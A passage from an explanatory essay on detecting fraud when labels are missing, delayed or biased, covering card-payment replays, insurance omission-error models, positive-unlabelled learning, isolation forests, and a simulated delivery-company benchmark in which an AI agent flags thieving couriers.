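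The replay could use only recorded labels, so unreported frauds counted as false alarms if a classifier flagged them. It delivered every complaint after exactly seven days, or 15 in the later tests. In practice some complaints take longer, and a system with a one-week limit would train on those frauds as honest payments until the complaints arrived. The classifier trained on delayed labels may therefore do worse in use than it did in the test.

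### What old labels cost

Comparing the unrealistic classifier with the one trained on delayed labels gives an estimate of the effect of verification latency. Both had complete labels for about a week of payments, but the delayed classifier's set was a week older. With the older set, card precision was 25% instead of 30% in 2014–15, and 21% instead of 25% in 2013. Investigators would therefore have found about a sixth fewer compromised cards because of the week's delay.

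The researchers also trained a classifier once and never updated it. They write at one point that it outperformed the classifier trained on delayed labels, but their own table shows the opposite, so this looks like a slip. In the tests with a 15-day delay, the table gives these results:

| | Card precision, 2013 | Card precision, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Every recent label (unrealistic) | 27% | 31% |
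| Delayed labels, updated daily | 24% | 24% |
| Never updated | 20% | 23% |

In the longer data set, the 15-day delay lowered performance by seven percentage points, and never updating the classifier lowered it by only one more. If fraud had changed slowly and steadily over those ten months, the never-updated classifier should have fallen much further behind. The figures seem to fit better with short waves of similar fraud that are mostly over by the time the labels arrive. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the results varied a lot from day to day.

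Fresh labels may also have helped because fraudsters used the same cards for several days. In practice, investigators would block a card after finding the first fraud, but the historical data still include the later frauds. The researchers left card numbers out of the training data so that the classifiers couldn't use them to recognise stolen cards. They kept the features that summarise a card's past spending, and the classifiers might still have recognised some cards from those.

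They also created abrupt changes by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. In ten such streams, card precision fell from the first month to the second by a relative 12.5% for the classifier trained on delayed labels and 7.7% for the averaged classifier. Part of each fall may come from differences in the amount of fraud, because card precision tends to rise when there are more compromised cards. In the 2014–15 data, all the classifiers did best in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards. But both classifiers faced the same months in the artificial streams, so the averaged classifier's smaller fall is some evidence that fresh answers helped.

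### Why weighting did not correct the selection

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a weighting method similar to Stripe's, called importance weighting, on the investigators' answers. The weight of a payment was

w = P(checked) / P(checked, given its features and label),

so payments that were especially likely to be checked counted for less.

With weighting, card precision for the classifier trained on investigators' answers fell from 32% to 25% on the 2013 data and to 26% on the 2014–15 data. The researchers blame the close connection between a payment's chance of being checked and its chance of being fraud. The payments most likely to be fraud got the smallest weights, although they were the most useful for ranking other suspicious payments. Weighting did help in a control experiment where the researchers chose training payments at random from those above €500. The weighted classifier also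 used a different type of random forest from the unweighted one, which may explain some of the fall in precision.

A more basic difference from Stripe's random approvals is that a card far down Worldline's ranking has practically no chance of a check, so investigators may have no examples of a new kind of fraud to weight.

The weights are meant to make the checked payments resemble all payments. Even perfect weights might have lowered card precision, because the classifier that had labels for all recent payments scored only 25% and 30% on that measure. But successful weighting should have improved the overall ranking, moving AUC towards 0.96. Instead, AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.85 on the 2014–15 data, so the weights also failed at their intended purpose.

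### Checking payments that look harmless

Investigators could collect better labels by checking some payments that the classifier doesn't rank as risky. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unworkable because investigators, whose job is to find fraud, would ignore requests to check probably legitimate payments just to gather information. Each such check would also replace a check on a high-risk card.

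At their card precision of 37%, five checks find just under two compromised cards on average. The five cards at the bottom of the list are presumably less likely to be compromised than the average card on it, so giving up those checks would miss fewer than that. In return, the firm might notice a new kind of fraud among payments that the classifier scores as low-risk. A classifier that learns only from checks on suspicious payments can miss such a change completely.

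In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues tested this on 12 million Worldline payments from 60 days. They set aside five of the 100 daily checks for exploration and tried several ways of choosing payments for them, including picking at random, picking statistical outliers, and picking payments with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. None of these improved on checking only the riskiest payments, and checking random payments or outliers made the results significantly worse.

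Carcillo and colleagues raised precision among the top 100 alerts by 5.84% by adding 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data each day and labelling them as honest. When they also used five checks on uncertain payments, the gain was slightly smaller, at 5.15%. In a second set of tests, which counted compromised cards instead of payments, the best method that assumed random payments were honest gained 3.21%, and exploratory checks again brought no improvement.

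The assumption is usually right because fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 1,000 random payments contain about two frauds. From the other 998, the classifier learns what ordinary payments look like, which it can't learn well from alerts. The method improves precision, but using it means accepting that a couple of frauds a day are recorded as honest. It also can't uncover fraud that nobody suspects.

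The experiment also doesn't show that exploratory checks couldn't uncover unreported fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day for 60 days would be expected to find less than one fraud. Checking uncertain payments was hardly better, since only 0.35% of those with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent. Carcillo and colleagues say that the rarity of fraud and the small number of checks may explain the result. Their simulated investigators could also only return the recorded label, so a check on an unreported fraud would have come back as "honest". A real investigator who rang the cardholder might have discovered the fraud, so the experiment left out the main possible benefit of exploration.

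Deng gives a formula for the smallest number of random audits a firm needs before it can approve payments automatically. Suppose a firm wants 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of these payments are fraud. If the audits find no fraud at all, it needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

audits of payments from the group it wants to approve. At five a day, this would take about 20 months. Even if investigators did nothing else with their 100 checks a day, it would take a month. During that time the earlier audits grow old. If the firm sets aside half of its 0.1% limit for changes since the audits, it needs 5,990. Deng's full method demands still more, because it has to allow for testing many thresholds over many periods.

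Deng also simulated audits on a public two-day sample of Worldline payments. In one test, he audited 20% of payments, assumed that the labels arrived three hours later, and made no allowance for changes in fraud. On average, the method approved 67.4% of payments automatically. Including the audits, staff had to examine 46% of all payments. The share approved automatically ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which payments were audited. When Deng made an hourly allowance for change equal to 2.5% of the fraud limit, the average share approved automatically fell to 5.4%.

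Delay also made a large difference. With audits of 10% of payments, the evidence was good enough to allow automatic decisions 25.4% of the time if labels arrived immediately, but only 2.9% if they took seven hours.

At Worldline's 2014–15 volume, auditing 20% of payments would mean about 37,000 checks a day. Deng's system needs so many partly because it sends every payment to staff unless the evidence supports an automatic decision, whereas Worldline lets payments through unless a rule blocks them. More audits don't always reduce the staff's work. In a larger set of online shop payments, staff had to examine 27% of payments with a 5% audit rate, 23.2% with a 10% rate and 37.6% with a 30% rate. The 5% rate left too little evidence for automatic decisions, while at 30% the audits themselves added too much work.

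A firm can also estimate the missing labels. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, temporarily replace each one with the model's estimated probability of fraud, after adjusting these probabilities to match the labels that have already arrived. In some real data sets, this recovered the model's recall but only partly corrected its precision. The method can undercount new kinds of fraud. If the model gives a fraud a 1% probability, the estimate counts it as one hundredth of a fraud until its label arrives, or permanently if it never does. Random audits avoid this problem, as Prati and de Faria point out. The correction also can't be tested on transactions that nobody ever checks.

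### When one group's frauds get more labels

Investigators may also check some groups of customers more than others. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, studied the effects of unequal data in controlled experiments. They used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They added artificial features, including membership of an invented group A or B, to control how the groups differed. For each kind of bias, they made ten versions of the data, trained several types of model on the first six months, and tested them on the last two.

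In one experiment, group A had four times the fraud rate of group B. The models differed in accuracy, but all tended to raise more false alarms among honest applicants in group A and to catch a larger share of its fraud.

Unequal labelling can make two groups look different even when they commit fraud equally often. Suppose 1% of applications in each group are fraudulent, but the bank detects 80% of the frauds in group A and only 40% in group B. The labelled fraud rates are then 0.8% and 0.4%. If a model has the same precision and recall in both groups according to these labels, its recorded false-alarm rate must be about twice as high in group A.

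Pombal and colleagues found that simple changes to the training data could even out the groups' error rates under some kinds of bias, but not under more complex ones. They knew which bias they had put into the data, but a bank would first have to find out which group's frauds were missing from its labels.

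## Spanish car insurance: estimating the fraud that claims handlers missed

A false insurance claim has no cardholder to dispute it, and the people who know about the lie have usually gained from it. Ayuso and Guillén (2003), in *El frau a l'assegurança d'automòbil*, describe two brothers, one with an expensive old car full of dents and the other with a small car and a cheap policy. They invent a collision, and the brother with the small car takes the blame so that insurance pays for the other's repairs. Agreements between Spanish insurers make this fraud easier, because after a two-car collision the innocent driver's insurer pays for the repairs quickly and recovers only a standard sum from the other insurer. The claim stays on file as honest unless an assessor sees rust on the dents before the garage repairs them.

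An insurer also has few earlier claims from the same driver to compare a new one with, because Spanish drivers had an accident only about once every ten years on average. A card processor, by contrast, can check a payment against dozens of earlier ones by the same cardholder.

Insurers, like card firms, can't measure what share of fraud they catch. Ayuso and Guillén mention Canadian studies in which assessors and investigators found only a third of the fraudulent claims they reviewed. In 2002, Artís, Ayuso and Guillén published an attempt to estimate undetected fraud from an insurer's files.

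### A model that allows for missed fraud

The files came from one Spanish insurer and covered 1,995 accidents between 1993 and 1996. The insurer had proved that the policyholder attempted fraud in 997 of them and had found no fraud in the other 998. The sample therefore contains a much higher proportion of fraud than the insurer's ordinary claims did.

For each claim the researchers had 20 features that an insurer knows almost as soon as the driver reports the accident. They include the driver's age, the type of cover, the hour, whether the police came and whether the two drivers were related. An ordinary logistic regression gives each feature a number of points, adds them up, and turns the total into a probability using an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Artís, Ayuso and Guillén added one more number, the omission error:

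P(recorded fraud) = (1 − omission error) × P(fraud, given the claim's features).

The model assumes that the insurer may record a fraudulent claim as honest, but never the reverse.

The researchers estimated the points and the omission error together. The estimated omission error was 4.7%, with a p-value of 0.043, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Ayuso and Guillén apply the model to a 30-year-old driver with third-party cover who accepts the blame for an accident and gives a suspicious account of it. The driver reported the accident promptly, the police didn't attend, and the two drivers are unrelated.

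| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.457 |
| Driver aged 30 | −0.690 |
| Licence held for 12 years | +0.060 |
| One earlier claim | +0.200 |
| Third-party cover only | +0.876 |
| Private car | −0.562 |
| Car six years old | +0.060 |
| Driver accepts the blame | +1.565 |
| Suspicious account | +0.624 |
| Total | 0.676 |

The curve turns a total of 0.676 into

1 / (1 + e^−0.676) = 0.663,

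so the chance of fraud is 66.3%. Multiplying by 0.953 gives 63.2%, the chance that the insurer ends up with a recorded fraud. The difference of 3.1% is the chance of a fraud that it misses, and the remaining 33.7% is the chance that the driver is honest. Ayuso and Guillén report the 63.2% as the claim's fraud level, although in their own formula it is the chance of a recorded fraud. An ordinary regression on the same files gives 61.1%.

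Suppose the insurer investigates this claim and finds nothing. The chance that it was fraud all the same is

3.1 / (3.1 + 33.7) = 8.5%.

A claim that started with a 10% chance of fraud would drop to 0.5%, while one that started at 95% would still have a 47% chance. An insurer could use these figures to decide which closed files to reopen.

### Five percent of what?

*Fraud Detection Using a Multinomial Logit Model With Missing Information* (Caudill, Ayuso and Guillén, 2005) summarises the result as 5% of fraudulent claims going undetected. But when Ayuso and Guillén accepted a prize for the work, they said that at least 5% of *paid claims* showed signs of fraud.

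Both statements fit the sample, because about half of it was fraud. If 997 proven frauds are 95.3% of the total, there were about 1,046 frauds, and 49 of them were among the 998 supposedly honest files. Those 49 are 4.7% of all the frauds and 4.9% of the supposedly honest files.

The two statements differ greatly when applied to an insurer's whole business. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, proves fraud in 2,000 and pays the other 98,000. If 4.9% of the paid claims are fraudulent, it has missed about 4,800 frauds, or 71% of the total. If it had proved fraud in 10,000 claims instead, it would have missed 31%. These figures follow from the 2002 model, provided the 998 files were typical of paid claims. The omission error of 4.7% applies only to a sample with as many proven frauds as honest files, so it doesn't measure the share of fraud that Spanish insurers missed. The 71% figure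 is close to the Canadian finding, but it depends on an assumed 2% rate of proven fraud.

If the insurer proves fraud in 2% of all claims, the chance that it records the claim in the worked example as fraud also falls, from 63.2% to about 3.4%. The 8.5% chance that the claim is fraudulent after an investigation found nothing stays the same, because it depends only on claims recorded as honest, and adding more proven frauds to the sample doesn't affect those.

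### How the shape of a curve produces an error rate

None of the 998 files records a later discovery that the driver had lied. The estimate of 4.7% comes from the S-shaped curve, which climbs towards 100% as the number of warning signs increases. If the insurer has proved fraud in only about 95% of the most suspicious claims, the model counts the remaining 5% or so as fraud that the insurer missed.

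The gap could also arise because some of the most suspicious claims are honest. A few honest drivers do hit a relative's car at night, with no police nearby, and report it late. If 5% of the most suspicious claims were honest and the insurer caught the other 95%, its records would look the same. The researchers assumed that the true curve reaches 100%, but the insurer's files can't confirm this.

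The evidence for any gap is also weak. Log-likelihood measures how well a model fits its data, and adding the omission error raised it only from −1,022.4 to −1,021.3. A standard likelihood-ratio test on those values gives a p-value of about 0.15, or 0.07 if the test accounts for the error rate being unable to go below zero. Both are above the 0.05 threshold, while the reported p-value of 0.043 is just below it.

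Bermúdez, Ayuso and colleagues (2008) later questioned the symmetric curve for a different reason. They used a lopsided curve for fraud data from the Spanish insurance market because the symmetric one fits poorly when one outcome is much more common than the other. Their objection doesn't apply directly to a sample that is half fraud. But a lopsided curve approaches 100% at a different speed, so it could easily give a different omission error for the same files.

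### Frauds that are not equally easy to miss

The formula uses the same omission error for every fraud, whatever the claim looks like. But insurers' staff send only the claims with warning signs to investigators and pay the rest, so a fraud with many warning signs is much more likely to be discovered than one with none.

The points for each feature are unreliable too. In the sample, 22% of the proven frauds happened at night, compared with 5% of the other claims, and the model multiplies the odds of fraud by about six for a night-time accident. Some of that increase may be real, since a driver who has been drinking has a reason to lie. But if investigators look harder at night-time accidents, they will prove more fraud at night even if drivers lie just as often by day. The model can't separate the two explanations, because it assumes that investigators miss the same share of fraud at any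 hour.

A subtle type of fraud that the insurer never catches would not change the estimate. Suppose that, besides the 49 missed frauds the model allows for, 100 of the "honest" files belong to drivers who promptly reported a real daytime collision, told a plausible story and added an old dent to the claim. These claims would have the same features and label as honest ones, so the researchers would have the same data and get the same result.

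| Subtle frauds among the 998 files | Missed frauds in total | True omission error | Estimated omission error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 149 | 13% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 349 | 26% | 4.7% |

The earlier problem of crude and subtle frauds applies here too, even though this method was meant to measure the frauds that were missed. It can estimate only the number of missed frauds that resemble caught ones. Ayuso and Guillén came close to saying so in their speech. They said that the insurer would very probably have discovered the missed frauds with a more thorough investigation, given what it already knew about the accident and the driver. They added that other frauds are so unusual that even a careful investigation would have trouble finding them, and those fall outside their system. That is presumably why they said "at least" 5%.

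### Dividing the honest files in two

Caudill and colleagues returned to the Spanish files in 2005 with a model that has three groups: proven frauds, honest claims, and frauds recorded as honest. The insurer's records identify the proven frauds but do not distinguish between the other two groups, so the researchers treated that distinction as missing information. Andersson, Olden and Rusina later examined the procedure for fitting this model, expectation-maximisation, in *Fraud detection by a multinomial model* (2020). The procedure starts with a guess at how likely each claim recorded as honest is to be a fraud, fits the model as if those guesses were right, uses the fitted model to improve the guesses, and repeats until they settle.

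The procedure needs some basis for recognising missed frauds, and Andersson and colleagues explain that the model assumes they have something in common with the proven ones. In the simplest version, each feature is worth the same number of points in both groups, and only the starting value differs. The ratio of missed to proven frauds is then the same for every kind of claim. In the worked claim it would be 3.1 to 63.2, or about 1 to 20, and it would be the same for any other claim. This is the single omission error of the 2002 model in another form, so agreement between the two methods on the same files would not be evidence that the assumption holds.

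Giving missed frauds their own points would be an obvious improvement, since a very tidy story, for example, might make a missed fraud more likely. But there are no confirmed missed frauds from which to learn those points. The procedure could find a group of "honest" files that differs from the others, but these might just as well be taxi drivers or people with new cars as missed frauds.

Caudill and colleagues' 2005 study makes the earlier work more useful to an insurer by showing that both models can give each "honest" file a probability of being a missed fraud, as in the 8.5% calculation above. An investigator can then open the files with the highest probabilities first. The ranking works if those files turn out to be fraudulent more often than the others, even if the estimated total is wrong.

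### Positive-unlabelled learning: good rankings, poor totals

The Spanish models are forms of positive-unlabelled learning, which uses confirmed frauds plus cases of unknown status. The simplest methods assume that the confirmed frauds are a random sample of all frauds, so caught and missed frauds should match on average. For example, if 22% of caught frauds happened at night, about 22% of missed frauds would have too.

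*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption can achieve and where it stops helping. The paper uses tax audits of firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market, where a firm without a fraud label may never have been audited or may have fooled the auditor. Its formula for a recorded fraud is the same as the Spanish one, but it estimates the chance of fraud with a much more flexible model that also uses links between firms.

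The omission error hardly affects how firms are ranked. Suppose one firm has an 80% chance of being fraudulent and another has a 40% chance. If auditors miss a third of all frauds, the chances that they record a fraud are 53% and 27%. The first firm still ranks higher, as it would with any omission error that applies equally to both. A tax office that can visit only ten firms can therefore choose them without knowing how much fraud it misses.

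An estimate of the total does depend on the omission error, and Bourazas and colleagues prove that labels normally give only a range for it. The width depends on how certain one can be about the most suspicious cases. In the Spanish model, the chance of a recorded fraud levels off at 95.3%. If claims at that extreme are all fraudulent, the omission error is 4.7%. If one knows only that at least 97% of them are, it lies somewhere between

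1 − 0.953/0.97 = 1.8%

and 4.7%. If the share could be as low as 95%, the omission error could be zero. Even these ranges hold only if every fraud is equally likely to be missed, so they don't cover the added dents in the earlier example.

The researchers then tested their method on simulated data in which that assumption was true. Each simulation had 400 cases, of which 45 were fraudulent, and they labelled 15 of the frauds as honest, so the true omission error was 33%. Over 100 simulations the average estimate was 19%, and the method's margin of uncertainty contained the true value in only 47 of them.

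The ranking was much better, with an AUC of 0.95 across all 400 cases. On average, the 15 highest-scoring unlabelled cases included about six of the 15 hidden frauds, while 15 picked at random would include fewer than one. Dropping the omission error from the model changed the AUC by no more than 0.001, which agrees with the proof, but clearly worsened the estimated probabilities for the hidden frauds.

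A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values chosen before looking at the labels, and then adjusts it to fit the data. In a smaller example with 20 recorded and 10 hidden frauds, the prior for the omission error had an average of 23.8%. After the method had used all the data, the average was 23.0%, while the true value was again 33%. The labels had barely changed the average, so a tax office that treated the 23.0% as a finding would mostly be relying on the researchers' starting assumption.

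On the real Greek data, two of the six highest-ranked firms had already had a second, independent inspection, and both had broken the rules. The tax authority chose the other four for inspection after seeing the results. Two firms are a very small sample, and the authority had presumably reinspected them because something seemed wrong, so the result is only weak evidence that the top of the ranking is accurate. It provides no evidence about fraud among firms near the bottom.

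### What a random audit adds

Insurers fit their fraud models to the small minority of claims that adjusters choose for audit, then apply the models to every incoming claim, most of which an adjuster would never have sent for audit. If insurers audited claims at random, the labels would not depend on which claims look suspicious. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007) examined whether an insurer could get similar results without random audits in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*.

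Suppose 1,000 claims look identical in the insurer's database. Adjusters send 100 of them for audit because they noticed something not in the database, perhaps a nervous driver, and 40 turn out to be fraudulent. Another 36 of the 900 unaudited claims are also fraudulent. A model fitted to the audited claims would give each of the 1,000 claims a 40% chance of fraud, although the true share is 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%.

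Pinquet and colleagues corrected for this with two equations, one for the chance that an adjuster orders an audit and one for the chance of fraud. The equations share a term for anything the adjuster noticed that isn't in the database. If audited claims contain more fraud than expected from their recorded features, the model attributes part of the excess to the adjuster's judgement and lowers its estimate for unaudited claims.

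The researchers fitted the equations to a sample of suspicious claims that experts could choose whether to audit. The two equations corrected the overestimate of fraud, and the results came fairly close to those from random auditing. However, the results were somewhat unstable, shifting when the researchers changed which features went into the equations. An insurer with no random audits for comparison would struggle to tell which version to trust.

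Random audits avoid that choice but cost more. In the example of 1,000 identical claims, 100 audits chosen by adjusters find 40 frauds, whereas 100 random audits find about eight. To learn that the true rate is about 7.6%, the insurer spends the same on investigators but pays about 32 more fraudulent claims. Honest customers also wait longer for their money.

Insurers have good reason to prefer targeted checks. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* finds that the best policy for an insurer facing dishonest claimants is to send a claim to its special investigators when certain warning signs appear. The policy is also meant to deter fraud, so it can be worthwhile even when investigators find nothing. But an insurer that follows it strictly will have no fraud labels for claims without those signs, so it can't tell from its own files whether the list of signs has become outdated.

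Ayuso and Guillén recommend that insurers also keep investigating a random sample of claims that show no sign of fraud. Such audits could have tested their estimate that 4.9% of paid claims were fraudulent. If the estimate was right, an audit of 300 randomly chosen paid claims would have found about 15 frauds, and usually between 7 and 22. Finding 40 would have shown that the insurer was missing much more fraud than the model estimated.

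Which claims are eligible for audit matters as much as whether they are picked at random. Pinquet and colleagues' sample contained only claims that already looked suspicious, so even a random audit within it would not reach a claim with no warning signs. Timing also matters, because an auditor can check the car for rust before the repair but a year later has only an invoice and some photographs.

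### What the auditor can't recognise

A random audit removes the bias in which claims get checked, but the auditor can still miss fraud in the claims he examines. Joubert, in *Processus de détection et évaluation de la fraude sociale*, tried to correct for both problems in a study of French firms that underpaid social security contributions. She used inspection records for small and medium-sized businesses around Lyon. Inspectors had chosen firms they thought likely to cheat, which made fraud seem more common than it was. But they might also have missed some fraud in the firms they visited, which would make it seem less common.

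The second error is harder to correct. Suppose an insurer audits 1,000 random claims, of which 30 are crude frauds and 20 are subtle ones. The auditor recognises 27 of the crude frauds and none of the subtle ones, and so reports a fraud rate of 2.7% instead of the true 5%. Auditing 10,000 claims would narrow the margin of error around 2.7% but would not bring the estimate closer to 5%. If developers then train a model on the audit results, the 20 subtle frauds will be labelled honest, and developers will trust those labels too much because an expert checked the claims.

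A second auditor can recheck the same files, and fraud that only one auditor finds gives some idea of how much each misses. This helps only if they look for different things. Auditors with the same training will tend to pass the same repaired dent, and their agreement may then look like proof that the claim was honest. Searching for unusual claims without labels could bring different files to their attention, but somebody would still have to recognise the fraud.

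## A German car insurer: searching for fraud without using past labels

The Spanish models were built on the assumption that missed frauds resemble caught ones. An insurer can avoid that assumption by ignoring its fraud labels and searching for unusual claims. *Detecting Insurance Fraud with Isolation Forests*, a 2021 draft by Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, tested this approach on 10,174 car insurance claims that a medium-sized German insurer handled between January and July 2020. The insurer had identified fraud in only 52 of them.

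The insurer already had an expert system, a set of rules that gives each claim a risk score of up to 100. Claims handlers see the score but can overrule it in either direction when they decide which claims to send to the special investigation unit. In the three largest groups of claims, they sent about 140 out of 9,079. A supervised model, which learns from labels, would therefore have very few examples of fraud, and such models also tend to miss new kinds of anomaly (*RIFT*, 2026).

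### Isolating a claim with random splits

Debener and colleagues used an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate one claim from the rest. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017) starts from the idea that anomalies are easy to isolate because they are few and different from normal data.

Suppose six drivers claim €600, €700, €800, €900, €1,000 and €5,000 for broken windscreens. A computer picks a random amount between the lowest and the highest and divides the claims there. The gap between the two largest claims covers €4,000 of the €4,400 range, so the first split has a 91% chance of separating the €5,000 claim from the rest. Separating the €800 claim takes at least two splits, one on each side. The calculation uses only the amounts, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has ever proved fraud.

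With real claims, the computer also picks a feature at random for each split, such as the car's mileage. It continues until every claim is alone or the number of splits reaches a limit. In the draft's illustration, a large claim for a car with high mileage is alone after four splits, while an ordinary combination takes ten. The forest consists of many such trees, each with different random splits. The usual formula is

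anomaly score = 2^(−average number of splits / c),

where c is roughly the number of splits that a typical claim needs. For trees built from 256 claims, c is about 10.2, so a claim that takes four splits on average scores 0.76 and one that takes ten scores 0.51.

Debener and colleagues built two forests. They built the first to detect exaggerated claims, using the claim amount, the car's make, age, mileage and horsepower, and the description of the damage. They built the second to detect staged accidents, using the time and country, whether the police came, whether the policyholder was driving, any breach of the policy conditions, and the description of the accident. They used the fraud labels only to keep proven frauds out of the training data, so that all of those frauds were available for the test.

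### Claims that handlers suspected and the rules did not

Handlers sent a few claims to the investigators even though the expert system had given them a low score. The researchers tested whether these claims had higher anomaly scores, which would mean the forests had detected something that only people had noticed before.

For glass damage, the largest group, referred claims had higher exaggeration scores but not clearly higher staged-accident scores. In the fitted model, a glass claim with an average exaggeration score had about a 0.2% chance of such a referral, and one with the highest score in the data had about a 5.5% chance. The exaggeration score also predicted these referrals for collisions between cars. For other collisions, each score predicted them when the researchers tested it separately.

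The draft's introduction calls these claims fraudulent, but the test predicts only that a handler referred them to investigators, whether or not the investigators then proved fraud. Very few claims were referred, so a few different decisions by the handlers could have changed the result. The reported fit statistics imply five referrals among the glass claims tested, seven among the collisions between cars and six among the other collisions.

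Debener and colleagues also tested whether the anomaly scores helped predict proven fraud once the expert system's score was known. The table uses McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 if the model does no better than giving every claim the same probability and 1 if it predicts perfectly.

| | Claims tested | Proven frauds | Fit, expert system only | Fit, with both anomaly scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
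| Glass damage | 1,458 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Collisions between cars | 226 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Other collisions | 603 | 19 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Adding any two features would improve the fit a little, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A likelihood-ratio test on the reported values gives a p-value of about 0.002 for glass damage and lower values for the other two groups.

The scores are less useful for deciding which claims to investigate. In the fitted model, a glass claim rated harmless by the expert system but given the highest score in both forests has a 6% chance of being a proven fraud, compared with 0.07% for a typical claim. The 6% overstates the chance in everyday use, because the test included every proven glass fraud but only about a quarter of the other glass claims. The corrected figure is about 1.7%, or one fraud in 60 investigations. By comparison, 12 of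 the roughly 50 glass claims that handlers referred turned out to be fraudulent.

### Why the test depends on the old labels

The 1.7% may also be too low, because the insurer could prove fraud only in claims that a handler had referred. The researchers still used the labels to evaluate the forests, though not to train them.

This could make the forests look better than they are. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 unusual claims and 9,000 ordinary ones, and 2% of each group are fraudulent. If investigators check 10% of the unusual claims and 1% of the ordinary ones, they will prove about two frauds in each group. The recorded fraud rate is then 0.2% for unusual claims and 0.02% for ordinary ones. An anomaly score would appear to predict fraud very well, even though it had only predicted which claims look odd to handlers.

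One result in the draft counts against this explanation. Among glass claims, the score for staged accidents was only weakly related to whether a handler referred the claim, but strongly related to whether investigators proved fraud. If the forest had merely reproduced the handlers' suspicions, its score should have been related to referral at least as strongly as to proven fraud. This evidence is modest, however, because it rests on only 12 frauds.

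The test could also make the forests look worse than they are. If a forest gave a high score to a fraud the insurer had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm, as in the Worldline replay. So the draft can't show whether isolation forests find fraud that the insurer would otherwise have paid for.

### Checking new claims in a field experiment

Testing how well a method finds new fraud requires someone to investigate the claims it selects. In *Detecting insurance fraud using supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (2023), Debener, Heinke and Kriebel compared supervised and unsupervised methods in a field experiment with an insurance company. Isolation forests, an unsupervised method, succeeded in detecting new fraud, and the supervised models also did well despite having few labelled frauds to learn from. The two approaches used different input information to find new frauds,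 and the researchers recommend that insurers use both.

It makes sense that the two methods would complement each other. Suppose a garage files the same false windscreen claim 200 times, for an ordinary amount. A forest will need many splits to isolate any of these claims, because there are many of them and they resemble ordinary ones. But once an investigator has proved fraud in some of them, a supervised model can find the rest. A supervised model has no examples of a new kind of staged accident to learn from, but a forest may isolate one in a few splits.

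An isolation forest has also passed a practical test in health care. In *Anonomaly Analysis*, it picked out 50 of about 5,000 providers, and fraud inspectors investigated them. The inspectors found significantly more irregular providers than random selection would have produced. This is better evidence than agreement with old labels, though random selection is a weak baseline when few providers are irregular.

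The overlap between two methods can give a rough estimate of how much fraud remains undetected. Suppose a supervised model finds 30 new frauds and a forest finds 20, with five in common. The supervised model has found a quarter of the forest's 20. If it also found a quarter of all frauds, there are 30/0.25 = 120 in total. The two methods together have found 45 of these, which leaves 75.

This estimate assumes that a fraud found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If the methods use different information, frauds that are easy for one to detect may be hard for the other. The two methods then find fewer of the same frauds, which makes the estimate too high. Frauds that neither method can detect make it too low, as they did with the Spanish estimate, though random audits could reveal some of them.

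### Unusual honest claims and ordinary-looking fraud

The German data contain many odd values that have no obvious connection with fraud. One glass claim was for more than €100,000, although three quarters of glass claims were for €1,000 or less. One car was recorded as having 2,135 horsepower, and another as being minus 60 days old. Some of these are probably typing errors, but the forest for exaggerated claims uses claim amount, horsepower and car age, so it would isolate them quickly.

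*Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) makes the general point that fraud and anomalies only partly overlap. It adds that unsupervised methods often did worse than supervised ones in earlier research on insurance and other financial fraud.

Insurers can reduce the false alarms by choosing features related to fraud. Debener, Heinke and Kriebel (2021), in *Insurance Fraud and Isolation Forests*, propose a framework for this choice and evaluate it on more than 32,000 car insurance claims. But people choose the features according to what they already know about fraud. The two forests in the draft correspond to two familiar tricks, exaggerating the damage and staging the accident. Neither includes the date the driver bought the policy, so neither would flag someone who insured the car the day after damaging it.

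An insurer could turn the unusual cases into new labels. *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection in Mental Healthcare* (2025) does this with bills from mental health providers, relabelling bills without a fraud label as fraud for training if their anomaly scores are extreme enough. This gives a supervised model more examples, but if nobody investigates the relabelled bills, the model may only learn to recognise unusual ones.

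According to the same study, each split in an isolation forest considers only one feature, which makes complicated patterns harder to find. Better methods can fix that weakness, but no measure of unusualness will pick out a fraudulent claim that looks ordinary in everything the insurer records. An offender who knows what a typical claim looks like can copy it. For example, if a driver's windscreen costs €700 to replace and he claims €800, the amount is typical of honest claims, and his claim takes as many splits to isolate as they do.

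### A simulated company that records every thief

Because nobody has a complete list of the frauds in a real company, researchers sometimes test methods on a simulated company. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders in a year, where some couriers steal orders. AI agents were given 210 tasks and the company's business records, but not the simulator's list of thieves.

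One task concerned 308 couriers whom the company's automated risk engine had first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. The agent had to deactivate those who were stealing, of whom there were 78.

The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions. The longer one described how the thefts worked and what they cost. It also told the agent that how the engine had treated the couriers it warned in the first half of the year showed what thieves and unlucky couriers looked like. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed this advice. It labelled a courier from those months as a thief if the engine had deactivated him or staff had confirmed a theft, then trained several kinds of model on those labels.

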